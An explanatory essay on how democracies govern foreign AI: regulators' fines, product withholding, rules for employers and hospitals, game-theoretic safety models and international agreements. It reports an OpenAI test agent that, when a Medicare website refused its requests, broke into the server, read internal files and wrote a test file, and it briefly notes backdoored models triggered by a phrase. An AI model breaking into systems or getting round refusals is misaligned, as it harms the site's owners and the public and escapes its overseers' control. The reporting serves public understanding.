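| *Beyond Code*, 2025 | An 8.7% drop in productivity immediately after the block |

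The 50% figure refers to releases of new versions of programs, which are uncommon, and the study's broader measures of output showed no significant change. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that study with one of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and three other countries. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers got slightly more done, while experienced ones resolved fewer problems in their code. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that VPN searches returned to normal once Italy lifted the block.

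The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, got most of the changes it demanded from OpenAI, even though some people in Italy got around its block on ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to comply because it wanted to serve Italy openly, and because other European regulators had begun their own inquiries and could have copied the order.

The Garante had much less success in punishing OpenAI for its past conduct. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called this the first fine for generative AI under the EU's privacy law. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period, which would put that revenue at about €0.8 million.

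A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. Under the privacy law, if a company has its main European office in one EU country, the regulator there leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision. The court held that the Garante should therefore have passed its case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

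PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* points out that the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. The company set up the Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, but the court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts "one fine, zero survivors". PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the rule gives companies a reason to settle in whichever country suits them best.

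Under the AI Act, at least developers of general-purpose models should find it harder to choose a lenient regulator, because the Commission supervises all of them itself.

### When companies withhold products

A company can also respond to a rule by keeping a product out of Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones by about five months, blaming the Digital Markets Act. In 2024 Meta refused to give people and companies in the EU a license for its Llama models that could interpret images, and complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

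These cases arose mainly from privacy and competition rules rather than the AI Act. They show that a company can hold back one feature from the EU and keep selling its main products there, instead of complying or leaving altogether. Europeans lose something useful, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the company needed time to comply or wanted to turn its customers against the law.

Public control can be working even when a company withholds a product. If a regulator demands evidence that a chatbot handles data lawfully, and the company delays the chatbot until it has that evidence, the rule has worked. Voters may still decide that the rule's benefits don't justify its drawbacks.

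Open-weight models are a more serious problem, because the developer may have no European sales to lose. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them without sending data to China.

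The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork unless their models pose systemic risk. The full duties legally apply to the most powerful open-weight models. But a fine of 3% of turnover is little threat to a developer with no office, representative or assets in the EU, and a recall order cannot remove copies from private computers. The EU therefore has more control over companies such as OpenAI that sell access from their own servers than over a developer that gives its model away from abroad.

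### Pressure from Washington

Bradford's five conditions concern the regulator and the companies. None of them covers a foreign government that takes the companies' side, and the Trump administration has done so repeatedly:

| Date | US action |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump signs a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign fines and digital rules that target American companies |
| August 2025 | Trump threatens countries that keep such rules with tariffs and limits on chip exports |
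| December 2025 | The US trade representative threatens restrictions on European service companies, and names Mistral among the possible targets |
| December 2025 | The State Department bars Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped to shape its digital laws, from entering the country |

The threat to chip exports matters most for AI, because European developers and data centres depend on American chips. Tariffs would affect other industries too. A company weighs the cost of an AI rule against its own European sales, but a trade war could hurt carmakers and farmers who have nothing to do with AI, and they would complain to their governments.

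The EU has made some concessions. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, it agreed with the United States to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though it insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable. It later postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but said the main reason was that technical standards were missing.

The EU has also kept fining American companies. It fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, less than two weeks after Trump's August threat. It then fined X €120 million in December and Google again in July 2026.

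American pressure has not stopped enforcement, but it may have made officials slower or more cautious. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will be a better test, since American dominance in AI is central to Trump's policy and formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States, according to Bloomberg. If the Commission finds serious violations and then settles for promises, trade pressure would be one likely explanation. Others could be that it has few experts and that its legal theory about models in testing is untested.

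### What can a smaller market do?

A small country has the same legal power over its own territory as the EU, but a developer loses less by leaving its market. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue and earns 1% of it, or $400 million, in one small country. A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue would equal three years of its revenue from that country, so the company might leave rather than pay. If a fifth of its revenue there is profit, staying makes commercial sense only if compliance costs less than $80 million a year.

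That is still enough to justify complying with many rules. Adding an age check or a form that lets people opt out of having their data used in training costs far less than $80 million. Retraining a frontier model to meet a rule could cost much more.

Whether a company complies also depends on how much the product is worth to it. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay about C$100 million a year. Meta avoided paying by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, because news was worth less to it than the payments.

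A small market can gain influence by asking companies for what they already produce for a larger one. A developer that has written a safety plan for the EU would spend little on sending it to Australia as well. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein go further and adopt many EU rules through the European Economic Area, though they have no vote on them. Small countries that copy a larger market's rules get better compliance but give up some of their say over the content.

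Small countries also need staff to enforce their laws. Portugal's data protection authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines totaling €47,000, according to PPC Land. South Korea is a much larger market, and its AI law requires big foreign providers to appoint a local representative, but the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. No frontier developer would change how it trains its models to avoid a fine that small, though an order cutting it off from its Korean customers would be harder to ignore.

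## What can a democracy govern at home when the models come from abroad?

A country with few of a foreign developer's customers has little influence over how that developer trains its models, but it has full legal authority over its own hospitals, schools, banks and tax offices. People mostly encounter AI through institutions like these. Hospitals and schools have to be near the people they serve, banks need a licence from the country where they lend, and tax offices cannot move. Because these institutions can't avoid a limit on their use of AI by moving abroad, they have to obey it even if no rival passes the same law.

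Many employers and care providers already use AI. The Medical Republic's *AI in healthcare* describes an Australian government review that found AI being used to take notes in consulting rooms and provide company for residents in aged-care homes. In an OECD survey cited in ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026), 90% of American managers had at least one tool that automated part of managing staff, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. A company can move a call centre to avoid a labour law, so the case for domestic control is strongest for services that people need nearby.

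### Rules for the people who use AI

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, puts duties on employers instead of software makers. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. The employer cannot use a result the reviewer cannot confirm, and must tell the worker in writing that software played a part, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

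National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reports a worker for chronic absence when the worker was on protected leave. The employer has the same duty to catch that mistake whether the software was made in the United States or abroad.

Nobody has had to comply yet, so the law's effect is unknown. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that it is narrower than a bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The law also does not define "primarily", and a manager who approves every recommendation within seconds might claim to have checked it. European courts have faced this problem under the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had little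 more than a symbolic role in removing some drivers from its app.

A rule for users can also fail for reasons unrelated to foreign competition, such as a lack of enforcement. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits for racial and gender bias. When researchers led by Cornell University's Lucas Wright checked 391 employers, they found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders could not tell how many of the other 373 were breaking it.

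Workers can also win limits on AI through collective bargaining. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. The agreement that ended the strike barred studios from counting AI output as literary material, which protected writers' credit and pay, and from making writers use AI. Studios also had to tell writers when material they gave them came from AI. The agreement bound every studio that signed it, whichever model the studio used. It did not protect the number of jobs. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, though the 2023–24 season included the strike and a sharp cut in new series.

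Doctors and lawyers need a licence to work, which gives the government another way to control how they use AI. A new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Another stops lawyers from handing their core work entirely to AI. Both are too new to assess, but courts already punish lawyers for careless use. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers have since filed invented decisions in hundreds of other cases despite the threat of punishment.

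Liability law makes someone pay for harm after it happens. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A new EU product liability law, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, goes further. It treats software, including AI, as a product and lets an injured person sue the importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. It exempts free open-source software that developers supply non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for that product.

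Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy and use. In February 2025 Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from government devices. This kept the Chinese company's app away from official data, but Australians could still use it on their own phones. Australia also buys foreign AI with restrictions. iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs trials AI-enabled search* reports that the Department of Veterans' Affairs has tested a public search tool that is built on an OpenAI model and cannot reach internal systems or store personal data.

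Child protection laws often apply to the company that serves the child, wherever it is based. California Governor Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots the same day he vetoed the first No Robo Bosses bill (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The chatbot law has required safeguards for children since January 2026. Its effect is hard to isolate because Character.AI, one of the largest services, had already stopped open-ended chats with under-18s after parents sued it.

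Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s offers clearer evidence that foreign companies will obey such a law. Within about a month of its start in December 2025, the platforms had closed or restricted some 4.7 million accounts. However, some children opened new accounts, so the figure does not measure how many stopped using the platforms.

### A hospital with a downloaded model

Suppose a hospital in California downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers to suggest diagnoses. The model misses the signs of a stroke, and a doctor who trusts it sends the patient home.

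AB 1979 requires a licensed professional, not the model, to make the decision. The state medical board can discipline the doctor for careless work. Federal privacy law protects the patient's records, and the hospital can comply more easily because it runs the model on its own machines, so the records need never leave the building. The Food and Drug Administration would normally have to clear a diagnostic tool that a company sold as a medical device, but its power over a tool that a hospital assembles for itself is less certain. None of these rules depends on the Chinese developer's cooperation.

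A patient harmed by a foreign model in a California hospital would sue the doctor and the hospital, and their insurers would pay if they lost. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The state also caps compensation for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, so the patient might bear part of the loss. The hospital could try to recover money from the developer, but the licences of free models usually disclaim liability, and the developer may own nothing in the United States for a court to seize. The threat of a lawsuit makes the hospital more careful but has little influence on the company that trained the model.

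A regulator could learn a lot by testing the model on past cases. It could rely on the results for longer than with a model on a company's servers, because downloaded weights stay the same until the hospital changes them. But it could not learn from the weights alone which patients' records the developer had used. If the training data included few older women, for example, the model might be worse at diagnosing them. If the data included the test cases, the model's scores would be too high. Someone might also have trained the model to behave badly when a particular phrase appears in its input, and ordinary tests could easily miss that.

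Even a regulator that can question a developer may have to rely on the developer's answers. When the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigated OpenAI, it relied on the company's statements to describe how OpenAI filtered training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hospitals also want more guidance. TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), an Australian review, found widespread support for advice specific to health care, which could include evidence on how AI affects particular groups of people.

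### When a rule for users makes AI less safe

If hospitals must check a model's work, its developer might do less checking. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this danger in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using a game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a field such as medicine and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

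In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, because any further improvement would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. The product therefore reaches a safety level of 0.5 without any regulation.

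Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49. The developer can then stop spending on safety, because the specialist would still make a tiny profit by doing all the safety work. The product would be slightly less safe than without the rule. The table compares this with stricter rules. Its two middle rows apply the paper's formulas with an equal split of revenue and do not appear in the paper.

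| Minimum safety required | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist only | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 makes the product safer. Any minimum in between makes it less safe, and one just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues proved that in this version of the game, as long as both companies get some of the revenue, there is always a weak rule for the specialist alone that reduces safety. They found the same problem in simulations where the companies also invested in performance.

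Suitable rules for both companies avoid the problem, and both can earn more than they would without regulation. The companies could promise each other the effort that the rules would require, but the specialist moves last and would profit from doing less than it promised. A law makes the promise credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

A country that can regulate only the hospital should therefore avoid setting a minimum slightly below what the market already provides. A much higher minimum works in the theoretical model, but it leaves the specialist with no profit and little reason to stay in business. The government could help with the cost, or it could let hospitals buy only AI models whose developers have documented their safety tests. That purchasing rule would shift some of the burden back to developers who want the hospitals' business, even if the government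 has no legal power over them.

The danger is smaller for free models. In this game, a developer that earns nothing from a hospital's use of its model has no commercial reason to add safety, so it has no safety measures to cut in response to a weak rule for the hospital. A developer that sells one model worldwide is also unlikely to make it less safe because one small country regulates its hospitals, though it might if most of its large markets did the same.

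The game treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A real hospital can have a doctor confirm a model's diagnosis, but it may be unable to find or remove a hidden flaw in the model. Rules for hospitals are therefore a poor substitute for tests that only the developer can run.

### Harms without a local user

All these rules depend on having someone in the country to regulate. Licensing rules and union contracts do not bind a criminal abroad who uses AI to attack a hospital. The government can still require the hospital to defend itself, but it may have to act fast. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its first use in an attack had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

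These rules also do not cover a model that a foreign developer uses only inside its own company, since no hospital or employer elsewhere would know it existed.

Domestic rules on AI also leave a gap for imports. A shop in California can sell clothes from a foreign factory where software fires workers without any human review, and a television channel can buy a series that AI wrote for a studio outside the Hollywood agreement. Governments can restrict imports based on how they were made. From December 2027, for instance, the EU will ban goods made with forced labour. But customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a shirt whether software fired the worker who sewed it. Imported services are easier to control if the buyer is a regulated institution, since a hospital that sends scans abroad still owes its patients proper care.

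### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent was an unreleased system in an internal test, so no rule for Australian users would have covered it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The information the agent obtained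 included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review after the attack on Hugging Face. In early September Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in California, but the government still received no formal notice. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security flaws.

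Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, noticed the email a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the site offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only partly effective.

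The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record the breach and another 29 to tell Australia, and officials took nine more to tell the prime minister's office. A reporting law would mainly shorten the 29 days. The EU's AI Act gives makers of the riskiest models 15 days to report serious incidents and two days for the most severe, according to Fortune (2026). Under a 15-day limit starting on 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the breach, Australia would have heard two weeks earlier, but only if the breach had counted as serious, and Australian ministers called its impact minor.

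Officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to disclose the breach unless both sides agreed. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and set up a task force. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

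By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. That day Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

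Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The company was also spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

Australia has not punished OpenAI. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and Marles said the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. But HeadTopics reports that the federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Courts have not decided how a law written for human hackers applies when no person told an AI agent to break in.

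The government dropped ten proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in 2025, according to Region (2026), but the breach changed its plans. In November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, though it did not publish the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for an AI safety regulator, independent tests of models, and penalties for companies that don't report incidents quickly. The government is also considering making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their AI from causing harm. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

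Australia has no frontier AI law and no frontier developer of its own, but it still obtained an apology and, the next time, a faster warning. It had some influence because OpenAI has staff and customers there, including a government department. A foreign criminal, or a developer with no business in Australia, would have had much less reason to send the email or attend the hearing.

### Which harms can home rules reach?

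The table assumes that the government has enough staff to enforce its rules.

| Harm | Can home rules reach it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| An employer fires someone because of a software error | Yes | The employer is in the country |
| A bank's AI unfairly refuses a loan | Yes | The bank needs a local licence |
| A hospital's downloaded model misses a stroke | Partly | The hospital can be made to pay, but its regulator cannot see how the developer trained the model |
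| A commercial chatbot harms a child | Mostly | The company wants to keep its local customers |
| A child is harmed by an open-weight model on a home computer | Hardly | No company is providing the service |
| Foreign criminals use AI to attack a power company | Partly | The government can require better defences but may never catch the attackers |
| A foreign developer's test agent breaks into a government website | Mostly after the fact | The developer has local staff, customers or assets |
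| A foreign developer loses control of a model it uses only internally | No, until the effects cross the border | The developer and its computers are abroad |
| Imported goods come from a factory where AI fires workers | Only with proof from abroad | Inspectors cannot tell from the goods |

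## Can democracies get rival countries to accept limits?

Domestic law cannot reach a model that a foreign developer never sells, and a country that slows only its own developers may lose its lead. Both problems would shrink if rivals accepted limits too. Rivals may refuse because they want to win the AI race or because they are afraid of losing it, and how a democracy should seek their agreement depends on the reason.

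### Greed or fear

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other holds back. In an assurance game, each does best when both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table lists country A's payoff first, then country B's. Again, only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
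| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The games differ only in the value of racing alone, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game. In the assurance game, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. The two can still get stuck racing, because neither wants to be the only one to stop, but they could stop if each had good evidence of what the other was doing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that used the same evidence to confirm its rival was holding back would learn only that it could safely cheat.

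In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be an assurance game and would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of a race believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman point out three dangers that follow from these beliefs.

The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack the data centres where it was being built. The project would also be hard to keep secret, and if spies could steal the work, the leader's progress would help its rival keep up.

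The country might also lose control of the system. A lead would be decisive only if AI improved too abruptly for anyone else to catch up, and such abrupt progress would leave researchers little time to develop safeguards. Even a controllable system would endanger democracy, because the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their government. A race would make this more likely, because the project would move quickly and in secret.

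Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs favor holding back more strongly than those in the table. Each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In the table's assurance game, it would need better than even odds. The paper does not calculate these thresholds, but they show why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still be enough.

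Governments may see these payoffs differently. Someone who accepts the military premise could object that the payoff for being the only country to hold back is far below 0. If it were −20, a country would have to be more than 72% sure that its rival would also hold back before doing so itself. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that cared only about its own survival would then build it.

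One government that believes it can win safely is enough to start a race. It will race whatever its rival does, and the rival will race in response. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he values winning more than Katzke and Futerman think he should. Accidents could change such beliefs, so rivals have a reason to share evidence of danger even if they agree on nothing else.

### Promises that depend on the rival

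Leaders can start with reciprocal steps. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap or withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar cuts eight days later. They signed no treaty and set up no inspections. This approach was quick, but each country could risk it because it kept thousands of other nuclear weapons.

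A law that takes effect only when others act gives firmer assurance. Suppose American law limited training only while China observed the same limit. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, China could no longer get 4 by racing alone. It would get 3 if it observed the limit and 1 if it didn't. The United States would lose nothing if China refused. A conditional law would therefore avoid the main objection to the Sanders bill, which would start an American pause without waiting for other countries.

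The law must also stop American companies from racing ahead once China has held back. Democracies have an advantage here because anyone can read their statutes and courts can enforce them against the government's wishes. China's leaders would find it harder to prove that a Chinese law bound them, so the United States would need evidence of what Chinese developers were doing.

A government can easily avoid keeping a conditional promise if the conditions are vague. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, the EU offered to raise its target for cutting emissions from 20% to 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. The EU never decided that they had, and the higher target never took effect. An AI law that depends on a rival's actions would need a measurable trigger, such as a limit on computing operations, and would have to name who decides whether the rival has met it. If that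 decision were the president's alone, the president could block the law by never making it.

Conditional laws also give the rival a veto, so they make sense only for rules that lose much of their value when one country acts alone. Congress could require safety audits immediately and make only a limit on training conditional.

### The Montreal Protocol

A group of countries can also punish those that do not join. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 for racing alone would lower that payoff from 4 to 2 and produce the assurance game. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly penalized countries outside the agreement to help limit CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer.

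A country outside the treaty could have kept producing cheap CFCs and taken customers from countries that had stopped. To prevent this, the negotiators restricted trade with non-members. From 1990, members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell to them either. Members also banned imports of non-members' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. A country that obeyed the treaty's limits without joining could avoid these restrictions.

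The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to sell. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argued that the trade restrictions made countries want to join once enough others had.

Threats alone did not persuade every country to join the Montreal Protocol. China and India joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for replacing CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

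Scientists could check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, were rising again, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. But in 1993 the treaty's members decided that it was not feasible to ban imports of goods made using CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. Customs officers would have similar trouble identifying goods made in a factory run by AI.

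### The global minimum tax

Low-tax countries created a similar problem for governments that wanted to tax multinational companies. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The agreement works even if some countries keep their taxes low, because others can collect the difference.

For example, a German group might earn €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country collects €5 million, and Germany adds a top-up of €10 million. If Germany did not collect the top-up, other countries where the group operates could divide it among themselves. (The real calculation leaves out part of the profit, based on the group's local payroll and equipment.) Since the group pays 15% anyway, the 5% rate no longer attracts it, and the low-tax country might as well raise its own tax and keep the €10 million. Ireland, Switzerland,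 Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have all introduced top-up taxes at home, and Bermuda, which long had no corporate income tax, now charges large multinationals 15%.

The United States got out of much of this agreement. Trump declared in January 2025 that it had no force in the country, and Republicans in Congress prepared a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In June the other G7 countries agreed to an exemption, and Congress dropped the tax. The wider group of countries, by then nearly 150, approved the exemption in January 2026. Other countries can still tax the profits that American companies earn within those countries' borders, but they can no longer collect the top-up on what the companies earn elsewhere. The justification was that the United States already has minimum taxes of its own.

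The minimum tax therefore changed the behaviour of small countries that had been attracting foreign profits, but not of a country powerful enough to retaliate. An AI club might similarly stop developers from moving their training to a lightly regulated third country, but have much less effect on the United States or China.

### What an AI club would need

To follow the Montreal model, a club would have to control something that outsiders want and cannot easily make. Advanced chips fit this well, because the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands dominate different stages of producing them. But the club would also have to offer chips to countries that accepted its limits, which the United States does not do. Its export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best chips based on where the companies have their headquarters. China cannot gain access by limiting its own AI training,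 so the controls slow it down without giving it a reason to accept limits.

Offering chips would be risky, since a country could take them and then break its promise. Renting them out would be safer than selling them, because a data centre in a member country can cut off a customer. The offer would also lose value as China learned to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they are allowed to buy because China is trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was "probably many years behind".

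A club could copy the minimum tax as well. If a developer's home country required no safety test, any member country where the developer sold its model could run the test and bill the developer. A government might then prefer to test its own companies rather than let foreign officials examine their secrets. Members would need a common test and would have to accept one another's results. The EU already has part of such a system, because its AI Act applies to models trained abroad. Although another country can collect a missing tax later, it cannot test a model that the developer keeps to itself.

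AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes. No trade penalty is likely to deter a government that expects AI to give it a decisive military advantage.

### Checking what a rival is doing

Countries often fail to control weapons because inspections would reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing secrets that would weaken the country's defences. Striking this balance is easiest when a military technology looks different from its civilian version and few other parts of the economy or the armed forces use it.

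General-purpose AI fails both tests, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty covering all of it could work. They are more hopeful about a treaty limited to superintelligence, which they expect would need unusually large data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Satellites could spot such sites, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could add evidence.

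That seems too optimistic for the industry in 2026. Commercial companies train the most advanced models and run earlier ones for customers in the same kind of data centre. A satellite can show that a site has enough cooling equipment for 100,000 chips, but not whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, an inspector would need records from the chips or access to the building. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

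Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) are more pessimistic about verification in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. Inspectors can count a country's bombs without making them less destructive, but a cyber weapon is of little use once the enemy has seen it. They also write that great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those smaller countries accept for nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union did station inspectors at each other's missile factories after a 1987 treaty, but the treaty banned only some types of missile and left both countries with plenty of others.

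This fits Emery‑Xu and colleagues' broader finding that there is no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They think national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI, but less so for its development. For the military side of the technology, they consider four international arrangements potentially viable:

| Arrangement | How it would work | Main difficulty |
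|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with rules on use | Countries that have the technology keep it from others and agree on how to use it | AI is easier to copy and move than nuclear material |
| Intrusive monitoring | Governments or an international body supervise AI development everywhere | Great powers would have to accept inspections |
| International monopoly | One organisation controls the most advanced AI | Countries may lose some of their sovereignty |
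| Hegemony | One country gains a lasting lead and makes the decisions | It raises the most serious ethical concerns |

Only non-proliferation has a strong precedent, the treaty that has tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation may have to be the foundation for governing AI, though they say it is too soon to choose. It would suit the United States and China because both would keep their own systems. American chip controls and China's proposed ban on exporting AI that is good at hacking are steps in this direction, and neither required a treaty. But non-proliferation would leave the two main rivals free to race each other.

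### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May, neither government mentioned technological competition in its official account of the summit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. By September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both had announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

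The September statements gave few details. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share. The two governments' accounts also leave it unclear how far the dialogue has got. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's Commerce Ministry said a first session had already taken place in September, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the inaugural talks would be in November.

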